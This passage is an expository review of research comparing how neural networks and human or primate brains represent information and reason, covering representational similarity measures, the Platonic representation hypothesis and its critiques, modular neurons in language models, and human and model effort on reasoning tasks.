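The first network ranks the pairs in the same order as the brain region, so their rank correlation is 1. The colour network ranks them in the opposite order, so its correlation is −1. Comparing systems this way is called representational similarity analysis, and James Fodor's group used a version of it to study sentences with swapped roles. With only three pictures, two unrelated systems would produce the same order by chance one time in six, so real studies use hundreds or thousands.

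Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two complete tables of similarities and gives a score from 0 to 1. The nearest-neighbour measure depends only on whether each picture has the same closest neighbours in both systems, not on the distances between pictures. In the brain region, the dog's closest neighbour is the cat, the cat's is the dog, and the car's is the cat. The first network has the same closest neighbour for all three pictures and scores 1, while the colour network matches on none and scores 0.

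### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same events.

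Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with LLMs by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the LLMs only the captions. The better an LLM was at predicting text, the more closely its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also improved the match.

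To explain how text and pictures could lead to the same representation, they described an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some training methods make the similarity of two items' vectors approach the items' pointwise mutual information:

log [ *P*(*a* and *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*)) ]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose forks appear in 2% of scenes and plates in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.08% of scenes. If they appear together in 1.6%, that is 20 times as often, and the formula gives log 20. In the idealized world, counting how often forks and plates appear, separately and together, would give the same result in photographs as in text, so both networks would learn the same similarities. To try this with colours, Huh and colleagues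 arranged them by how often they occur together, first in images and then in text, and both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that a sentence may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph. Their highest score for the match between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

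### Why harder tasks might leave fewer solutions

A network that only has to tell dogs from cars could rely on fur, legs, wheels or shiny surfaces. If it must also tell dogs from wolves and work out which way an animal is facing, most of these features are no longer enough. Huh and colleagues argue that each additional task rules out some representations, so systems that can do many tasks must have more in common. They think systems also converge because larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and because training tends to favour simple solutions.

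This argument is meant to explain why competence should narrow the range of possible designs, which the universality arguments about reasoning did not do. But many solutions can remain even after the range has narrowed a great deal. For example, a system could correctly answer any number of questions about who chased whom whether its code for "dogs chase cats" used perpendicular or nearly parallel role vectors, so the choice between the two codes would have to come from the preference for simple solutions.

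In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) used 50 dimensions per model to describe how each of 162 vision models organized 22,248 photographs of objects. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The most widely shared dimensions tended to group objects by kind, such as animals or food. People could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared.

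Mahner and colleagues found no relationship between how many dimensions a model shared with other models and either its accuracy at classifying images (a correlation of −0.04) or its number of weights (0.08). If competence drove convergence, better models should share more. Networks of one design, each trained on a single narrow task, shared little with other models, though those trained to recognize objects or scenes shared more than those trained on simpler image processing. These results fit the argument from many tasks better, since a high score on one benchmark doesn't show that a network can do many different things.

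### Shared dimensions in networks and brains

Michael Bonner, who worked on that study, had earlier asked whether the representations that networks share with each other are also the ones they share with people. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined over 200,000 dimensions from vision networks that differed in their starting weights, designs or tasks. They measured how well each dimension could be predicted from other networks and from brain scans of eight people looking at 872 pictures.

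Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, meaning that they were found in only one network and were absent from the scans. A small number scored high on both. Hardly any were brain-like but found in only one network, which suggests that the details of a network's design and task contribute little to its similarity to the brain. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each trained network, its score on representational similarity analysis hardly fell, and on average rose slightly. Untrained networks with random weights also shared some dimensions, such as broad gradients of light and dark, but these resembled the brain much less.

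In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) looked for sentences and pictures that different networks represent in similar ways, and others that they represent differently. The networks matched the brain better on the items they represented similarly. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that networks resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations.

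The largest comparison, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used CKA to compare 594 vision models and 36 LLMs with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Similarity to the brain correlated at 0.89 with the LLMs' average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and at 0.53 with the vision models' accuracy at classifying images. Model size could explain part of this, since larger models tend to do better on tests. When Shen and colleagues controlled for size, the correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31, according to the slides for their 2026 conference paper.

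The people in the scanner looked at pictures, while the LLMs read captions of them. As the conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* acknowledges, the result for LLMs therefore concerns the meaning of what people saw. It shows that models with better test scores also represent scenes more as the brain does, but it doesn't show how either the models or the brain reasons.

*Monkey See, Model Knew* used vision models and LLMs to predict the brain responses of four people and six macaques to the same thousand captioned photographs, and the pattern of results was very similar in both species. Macaques don't have language, so an LLM's success at predicting visual activity can't show that the brain's visual areas use anything like language. The captions and the visual areas probably just contain some of the same information about what is in the picture.

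Shen and colleagues also followed several models through training. In the language models, similarity to the brain levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their final level. Earlier similarity to the brain helped predict later performance in nine out of ten cases, while earlier performance helped predict later similarity in three out of ten. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a step towards higher ability. But these representations could also appear early because they are easy to learn. A network may learn early that dogs resemble wolves because it can learn this from almost any data, whether or not its later abilities depend on it.

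### What a similarity score means

Two networks that produce nothing but random noise should have a similarity of zero. In practice, they often don't. If each has *d* units and researchers compare them on *n* pictures, their CKA score averages about

*d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 pictures and 1,024 units each, the similarity score for random noise is about 0.5, and with 4,096 units each it is 0.8. The effect is smaller in trained networks because their activity varies in fewer independent ways than noise, but a wider network can still seem more similar to others just because it has more units.

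Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified this problem and a second one, caused by the number of layers, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. More capable networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if their representations weren't becoming more alike.

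To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures in one network, so that its response to a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, 200 times. Only the part of the real score above nearly all the shuffled scores then counts:

corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

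If the real score is 0.6 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. A real score below 0.5 would become zero.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision models and LLMs from the original study. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the LLMs' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Width hardly affects this measure, because two unrelated networks share neighbours only by chance. With ten neighbours per picture and 1,024 pictures, such networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The 0.16 that puzzled Huh and colleagues is therefore well above chance, but it means that two models typically agree on fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours.

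Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them. In the earlier example, a network could put the car almost as close to the cat as the dog is and still have the same neighbours as the brain region. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the original without refuting it. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work took place, goes further than the paper and says the findings suggest that AI systems don't converge on a single representation of reality. The paper reports little evidence for global convergence in the models tested. According to the article, the researchers who proposed the original hypothesis responded constructively.

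The correction probably matters less for the 630 models, because Shen and colleagues had nearly 25,000 brain responses for each person, and a larger *n* reduces the inflation from width. They also averaged over groups of layers, which avoids some of the inflation from choosing the best match. Still, a brain-alignment score that rises with model size needs this kind of check before anyone treats it as evidence of convergence.

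Even a perfect score would not settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and also to wolves seen from far away. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dogs or distant wolves" and never be wrong. Its correlation with the pictures is the same either way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share much semantic structure but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality. The shared structure is what matters for a comparison with human reasoning, and it could reflect common human habits of description as easily as it reflects the world.

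### Predicting the network from the brain

A network could have three units, two that match two neurons exactly and a third that responds to a fine texture the brain does not respond to. The usual test measures how well the network predicts the neurons, so this network would get a perfect score. But nobody could predict the third unit from the neurons, and the network may depend on that unit to recognize objects.

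Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto therefore ran the test in both directions. They recorded neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, an area that helps them recognize objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the group showed the monkeys and networks 1,320 images of ten kinds of objects, including bears, chairs and planes, and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

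The preprint *Reverse Predictivity* reports that good networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. This asymmetry seems to be specific to the networks, rather than a result of recording too few neurons, because neurons from one monkey predicted another monkey's neurons about as well in either direction. The unpredicted units could still have counterparts in parts of the brain that nobody recorded.

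These unmatched units fit Chen and Bonner's finding that most of a network's dimensions are specific to that network. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), the units that brain activity predicted best were better than the others at predicting which objects people and macaques would confuse. So a network appears to recognize objects partly as primates do and partly in some other way, and a test that only predicts the brain from the network can't detect the second part.

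In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) used networks to control neurons, altering images in ways that a network predicted would change a neuron's response. Two networks that predicted neurons' responses to ordinary pictures almost equally well differed greatly in how well their alterations worked.

### Overlapping worlds

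A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but it can't see red. Biologists use the term *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts in it. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which includes its senses, goals, body and energy supply. A network also has an Umwelt, set by its design, data and training objective. On this view, two systems share representations to the extent that they face the same constraints.

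The two hypotheses explain differences between representations in opposite ways. If there is one best representation, a system that departs from it has made an error or hasn't learned enough. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in people, and some birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. A bee with more brain capacity and data still wouldn't form human representations. Many conventional vision networks recognize objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

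The similarity between networks and people could then come from the training data, which people made. They took the photographs, usually of things they found interesting, chose the categories that the networks had to learn, and wrote the text. Chen and Bonner found shared dimensions in a few networks trained on very different collections of pictures, such as faces and places, but people had taken those pictures too. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, which might produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

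Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. Echolocation, vision and touch provide very different information, but each can reveal solid obstacles, which any animal that moves needs to detect. A weakness of their own hypothesis is that almost any similarity or difference can be attributed to overlapping or differing constraints unless someone specifies in advance which constraints matter. They propose to find out which ones matter by training networks on much more varied data, such as smells or echoes, and mapping which networks end up alike. If a network trained on a bat's echoes still organized objects as people do, that would support the universality hypothesis far more than the same result from another photograph classifier.

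For general reasoning, the two hypotheses may differ less than they appear to. An LLM that can discuss almost any human concern has to distinguish the things people distinguish, so its constraints overlap heavily with theirs. Both hypotheses therefore predict that it will share many human concepts. Their predictions differ for an intelligence that developed without human data, but there is no such intelligence available to examine.

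### From shared representations to shared reasoning

If networks and brains shared representations, they would make some of the same inferences. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lance Rips told people that one species of animal on an island had caught a new disease and asked how common they expected it to be in other species. They gave higher estimates for species that were more similar to the infected one. A network that represented the same animals as similar could make much the same guesses by extending a fact about one animal to its neighbours. Much everyday reasoning works this way, and agreement about which things are neighbours is the part of the Platonic hypothesis that the reanalysis still supported.

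But a representation doesn't determine what a system does with it. The small networks that learned modular addition by rotation and those that used the "Pizza" procedure both arranged the numbers in circles, but they combined them by different calculations.

Most of the evidence also comes from people or monkeys looking at something without having to solve a problem about it. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* found that networks predicted macaque neurons less well while the monkeys performed a task than during passive viewing. The drop was much larger for activity 170 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared than for activity in the first 100 milliseconds. The later activity probably depends more on signals that loop back through the brain, which most vision networks lack. Recordings made during the task were also better than those from passive viewing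 at predicting which pictures the monkeys would get right.

*Brain–Language Model Alignment* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies of language and concluded that models and brains may share abstract representational structures. Processing language is closer to reasoning than looking at photographs is, but a model and a person could represent an argument's premises in the same way and still reach the conclusion by different methods, or reach different conclusions.

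A more direct test would be to give a person and an LLM the same problem and check whether the same intermediate results appear in the same order. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas before it answered Austin. A person might also think of Texas first, or might go straight from Dallas to Austin. Most of these comparisons use brain scans that take more than a second each, which is probably too slow to detect such a brief step.

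## Separate systems for language and kinds of reasoning

Brain scans may miss such brief steps, but they can show which parts of the brain work harder in one task than in another. They suggest that different parts handle different kinds of reasoning, whereas one might expect the same parts to respond to every kind if all reasoning relied on one mechanism. In 2026, researchers reported a similar division inside LLMs.

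### Four networks in the human brain

Researchers find a person's language areas by scanning their brain while they read sentences and strings of made-up words, then looking for places that respond more to the sentences. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) summarizes evidence that these areas respond to both speech and writing, and do so similarly across languages, but don't respond to mathematics, music or computer code.

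Similar comparisons have identified three other networks. The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes more active as many kinds of tasks get harder, including arithmetic and reading code. Damage to it lowers fluid intelligence. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what someone else believes or wants, and an intuitive physics network responds when they judge, for instance, whether a stack of plates will fall.

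Some neuroscientists dispute this account. According to Hanna and colleagues, one group of critics thinks it relies too heavily on brain scans, and another doubts that the form of language can be separated from its use. An older dispute concerns whether people think in language or only use it to communicate their thoughts. The MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, whose laboratory did much of this work, holds that language is mainly for communication. The New York Times (2024) reports that the linguist Noam Chomsky and others reject that view.

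### Logic without language

Logic is a hard case for Fedorenko's view because logical arguments look so much like sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, most of whom did only some of the tasks. In one task, people judged easy and hard deductions. Given the rule "if the block is large, it is yellow," an easy deduction goes forward from "it is large" to "it is yellow," and a hard one goes backward from "it isn't yellow" to "it isn't large." The language areas responded to both kinds about as strongly as to ordinary sentences, since people had to read them, but they responded no more strongly to the hard deductions than to the easy ones.

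In another task, people had to discover the rule that turns the list 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7 (copy the last number to the front). The language areas responded slightly more when people were discovering a rule than when they were applying a known one, but the difference between their responses to sentences and to made-up words was over four times as large.

A comparison of hard and easy problems would miss any basic inference that the language areas carried out equally in both. Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with extensive damage to their language areas. Both were at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had great difficulty working out who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. discovered 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40, much like healthy people of their ages. On puzzles that involved finding the missing picture in a pattern, they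 scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages.

The men didn't do the deduction task, because it is in words, and the picture puzzles also involve discovering rules. So the evidence that people can reason without language is stronger for finding rules than for pure deduction. *Seeing inferences* provides some of the missing evidence for deduction. People in that study made simple deductions from scenes they watched, and their brain activity closely resembled the activity found in verbal reasoning.

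Baldo and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, had objected to earlier case studies of this kind, arguing that patients who have lost mainly grammar may still have inner speech, and that patients who can't match single words to pictures do reason badly. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, so the two impairments can occur together without one causing the other. This is a good reason to give more weight to patients who lose one ability and keep the other, though two patients is a very small sample.

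The scans also showed different brain activity for two kinds of logic. Discovering rules strongly engaged the multiple demand network, but hard deductions engaged it no more than easy ones and drew on other frontal and parietal areas. The McGovern Institute, the MIT centre where Kean did the research, calls this surprising because many scientists had expected the network to be important for logic.

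### Looking for the same division in language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for these divisions in six open LLMs with 24 to 123 billion weights. Fedorenko worked on both this study and Kean's. The researchers used 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers. In one pair, Ali feels joyful if he won the competition and sad if he lost. In another, a hollow rubber duck floats and an iron chain sinks.

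They then gave every neuron in the feed-forward layers a score for each task:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × (sensitivity of the answer to that neuron)

"The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A neuron that detects plurals gets a high score only if it also pushes the model towards "are". The score estimates the effect that activation patching would measure, without patching more than a million neurons one at a time.

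For each task, the researchers listed the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks automatically by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains.

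To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers disrupted one task's neurons while the model did another task. They set those neurons' activity to what it would have been on the altered problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't.

| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
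|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked one model how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when the researchers disabled its language neurons, and it got the physics wrong in grammatical sentences when they disabled its physics neurons.

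### How separate the neurons are

Suppose each list contains 2,000 neurons out of two million. An overlap of 12.9% then means that two tasks in the same domain share about 460 neurons, so more than three quarters of each list is different. An overlap of 3.0% means that tasks in different domains share about 120, whereas two random lists would share about two, so the domains are not fully separate.

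The separation is also strongest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues extended the lists to the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. They attribute the reduced separation to weaker, less specialized neurons that many tasks share, though longer lists also overlap more by chance.

Two controls tested whether the four groups come from the questions themselves. The first was GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, which did well on the language tasks but usually gave the same answer to both problems in a reasoning pair. In GPT-2, the same analysis separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but didn't separate those kinds from each other. So the questions alone don't produce the pattern. But the method looks for neurons that distinguish the two problems in a pair, and a model that responds to both problems in the same way has few such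 neurons. GPT-2 also has less knowledge of every subject, so it's hard to say whether the larger models' pattern reflects their reasoning or their knowledge.

The second control addressed vocabulary, since physics problems mention objects and social problems mention people. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording, using four different measures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping tasks by their neurons scored 0.78, while grouping them by the best measure of wording scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers allowed for wording, although the effect was weaker with the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences. These measures compare only the questions, while the neuron scores come from the point just before the answer. Sums have numerical answers and questions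 about feelings have emotion words, so neurons that favour one type of answer could account for some of the overlap.

The similarity of the tasks probably also adds to the overlap within each domain. The arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of sums in digits and in words, three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and seven of the nine physics tasks share a template. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so their assignment to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

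### Where deduction belongs

Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic and code because they expected all three to use the multiple demand network, but hard deductions did not engage that network in Kean's scans. If LLMs do group deduction with arithmetic, they differ from the brain in this respect.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the fewest directions in a layer's activity that a model needs to judge one-step deductions. Two were enough in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, where each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, and one was enough in Gemma-4-12B. Removing these directions lowered average accuracy on deductions from 99% to 51%, about what guessing would give, but left multiplication, memory and factual knowledge almost unchanged.

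This resembles the human result, but a single number is enough to record whether an argument is valid. The directions come from around the layer where a probe can first reliably detect whether the argument is valid, so they may encode the result of the inference and little of the computation that produced it. The models did worse on deductions with several steps both when the researchers removed these directions and when they kept only these directions, so the models must need more than these directions for logic.

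### Mixed results from earlier studies

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, had copied the brain-scanning method more directly and did not find separate systems. In 11 LLMs and five models that also process images, they looked for units that were more active for stories about false beliefs than for stories about outdated photographs, and for units that were more active for hard sums than for easy ones. Disabling the top 1% did no more damage than disabling random units. The units found with sums mattered more for questions about beliefs than those found with stories. The method may have failed because a unit can be very active without affecting the answer, an effect that Han's scores take into account.

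Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for ten tasks in five LLMs. The circuits for different language tasks had little in common, although the brain seems to have a single language network. But a circuit for one language task performed other language tasks better than it did tasks involving reasoning or factual knowledge. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that LLMs use some of the same mechanisms to work out both what people believe and what a speaker is implying, two abilities that also overlap in the brain.

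### From two cases to a principle

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity, the division of a system into specialized parts, may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. They compare it to echolocation, which evolved separately in bats and whales and is therefore probably a good solution to a common problem. Saving energy can't be the whole explanation for modularity, because training doesn't penalize an LLM for having active neurons. An earlier theory held that the brain specializes to save energy, since most neurons can then stay inactive during any one task.

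They propose that specialization prevents interference. A reader of a detective novel may have to think about a suspect's motives and a bullet's path at the same time, and the two lines of thought could get mixed up if they used the same neurons. Learning about one could also damage knowledge of the other, as when McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot how to add one while learning to add two.

Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, but LLMs learn from text that people wrote. People write about equations mostly in textbooks and about jealousy mostly in novels, so an LLM could pick up a human division of subjects from the way people sort their writing. The six models also share a basic design and probably much of their training data, so they are closer to one independent case than to six.

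Networks trained without text give some independent support. Han and colleagues cite simple recurrent networks that developed separate groups of neurons for the many small tasks they learned, and vision networks that processed faces separately from other objects. These results make it plausible that learners with varied tasks tend to specialize. They don't show that every intelligent system would divide its work into language, formal, physical and social reasoning, or that a system without such divisions would reason worse. To test the second claim, researchers would have to prevent a capable network from specializing and see whether it reasoned worse.

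### Experts matched to brain regions

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately turned each of three LLMs into six "experts", in sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content, through either prompt instructions or further training. They used each expert's internal activity to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories or reading passages, and ranked the experts by how well they predicted activity in each brain region.

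The matching expert ranked better than chance, on average, in all 18 combinations of model, method and set of scans, and the result was statistically significant in 12. Instructions to be an expert on zebra stripes or vintage typewriters had no comparable effect. Specialization hardly changed how well the models predicted the brain as a whole, so a single overall score would not have shown this effect.

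A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the models must already have contained the information that these regions respond to. But the people in the scanner were following a story or a passage, and a model that attends to the social content of that text will naturally predict activity in a region that responds to the same content, whether or not the two reason in the same way.

### One algorithm in several places

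Han and colleagues found separate neurons for physical and social reasoning, which in Marr's terms is a division at the level of implementation. Both sets of neurons could still run the same algorithm on different material. Damage to one set could then impair one kind of reasoning and spare the other, even though both work in the same way.

A common mechanism could also lie outside the parts they examined. They scored only feed-forward neurons, so they would have missed attention heads like those that work with variables in the "mip dov mip" puzzles. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude has a small set of internal patterns, called the "J-space", that it uses for many tasks. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.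 The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see "several points of close similarity" between the J-space and the global workspace, which in their theory makes information available throughout the human brain (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). A mind could therefore have specialized parts and still combine their results in one place.

In people, the multiple demand network is the most obvious candidate for the common core that Ruthenis expects, because it responds to many kinds of difficulty and damage to it lowers fluid intelligence. But such a core should be especially active during hard deductions, and in Kean's scans the network was no more active during hard deductions than during easy ones.

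## Comparing human and machine errors and effort

People take longer on hard deductions than on easy ones, and they get more of the hard ones wrong. Solution times and errors are much cheaper to collect than brain scans, and researchers can compare them with an LLM's without looking inside the model.

### What a match can show

Scores on two-digit sums don't distinguish Sara, who carries, from Omar, who uses tricks. Mistakes are more informative, though some agreement is due to chance. Two pupils who each get 80% of a test right for unrelated reasons will still be both right or both wrong on 68% of the questions:

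0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A person and a deep learning system can make the same mistake for different reasons. For example, forgetting a carry and estimating too low can both give 85 for 36 + 59.

Matching difficulty has the same weakness. Anna and Ben both need longer to sort 52 cards than 10, because there is more to sort. A pack already in order would be a better test, since Anna can add each card to the end of her hand while Ben still has to deal four piles. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the general principle that a match is poor evidence for a claim if the test was unlikely to expose a flaw in that claim.

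### Seconds and tokens

In their 2025 paper *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues compared the time people spent on seven types of problem with the number of tokens that reasoning models (LLMs trained to write a chain of thought) produced before answering. They counted tokens because a model's running time depends mostly on the computer. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

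*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used on problems with the time people took. Within each type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57. Across the types it was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points, and almost any system that works in steps would spend longer on a grid puzzle than on a sum.

Hu and Wang describe three published criticisms of work by de Varda and colleagues. Vankov and colleagues found that changing the effort setting of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and that the model wrote at length about 2 + 2. Hu had argued that a model's written steps may not represent its underlying computation. Marin Dujmović used birds and cars to argue that two things can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not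 claiming a shared algorithm.

Arithmetic is a finer test. Having to carry slowed people down when the sums were in digits, but not reliably when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in its token counts, which a general habit of writing long answers wouldn't explain. Hu and Wang also found that the match with people stayed the same at the low, medium and high effort settings. That result is less informative, because the effort setting hardly changed the number of tokens in arithmetic.

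Davidson (2025) found in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* that the reasoning effort of three frontier models predicted how long people took to decide. But The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a benchmark with 40 initial tasks on which models often put more effort into easier problems than harder ones. Extra training reduced this mismatch between effort and difficulty by 40.5% in a small model.

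The wording of a syllogism can reveal how hard the problem is, so a model could learn to write more whenever it sees "some A are not B". *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) therefore used abduction, or inference to the best explanation. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but nothing in the form of the question shows this.

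Arthur gave 160 such items to eight models and 120 people, each of whom saw 40. After controlling for text length, Arthur found that the correlation between token counts and the time people took ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for the comparison model, DeepSeek-V3, which Arthur had to prompt to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.33, not significantly higher than V3's, so the study doesn't establish that reasoning models match people better than other capable LLMs do.

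People were also more likely to miss the items that R1 missed. They were right 82.5% of the time on items R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong. Since people averaged 78.8% overall, R1 must have missed only about 17 items. People did slightly worse than guessing on these, which suggests that some official answers were debatable. People and models may have agreed because both chose a sensible explanation.

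### Persisting and giving up

People and models can find the same problems hard but respond differently to the difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem in de Varda's data. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts typically lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about twice as long as their successful ones. Part of the models' gap arose because they failed more on hard puzzles, but they still differed clearly from people after Wang controlled for the puzzle.

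The simplest explanation is that people often give up. In the quickest quarter of their failed attempts, they typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Models kept writing, and their failed attempts contained more words like "wait" and "hmm" than successful attempts of the same length.

Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by the same model. Results for intuitive reasoning showed the same pattern. In a relational reasoning task, however, separate analyses found that successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both people and models, and each model made only five to eight errors.

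People and models may differ only in when they stop working on a puzzle, so Wang's result doesn't show that they use different methods to solve it. A volunteer who gives up saves time and effort, while a model has no such reason to stop unless its training penalized long answers. The overall correlation between seconds and tokens could not have shown this difference.

### Learning what "wudsy" means

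A slower task lets researchers compare how people and models revise their answers. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used an earlier experiment in which people learned the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". Participants saw up to five shapes at a time, judged which were wudsy, and then learned the right answers. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the same colour as another object". The Brown University study appeared in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in February 2026.

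The comparison covered 112 rules. People saw shapes, while the LLMs read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle". In the last quarter of each list, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time on rules about an object's own features, and people were right 93.2% of the time. On rules that compared an object with others, people were right 79.2% of the time and GPT-4 73.7%.

GPT-4 also stated its rule each time before labelling the shapes. Its labels fitted the stated rule about 96% of the time, though it could have done this just by reading the rule it had just written. When the correct rule was "the same colour as another object", its final rule was "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))". It seemed to be adding exceptions instead of finding the relation. People might do this too, but the earlier experiment did not obtain usable descriptions of their rules.

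The main comparison used Gemma-7B, a small open LLM from Google. Loo and colleagues trained it further to predict how many people would call each shape wudsy. On new lists, it explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers. It did better than the leading symbolic account, a Bayesian program that builds rules from operators such as "and" and "not". Researchers had also fitted that program to human answers, so the comparison was fair.

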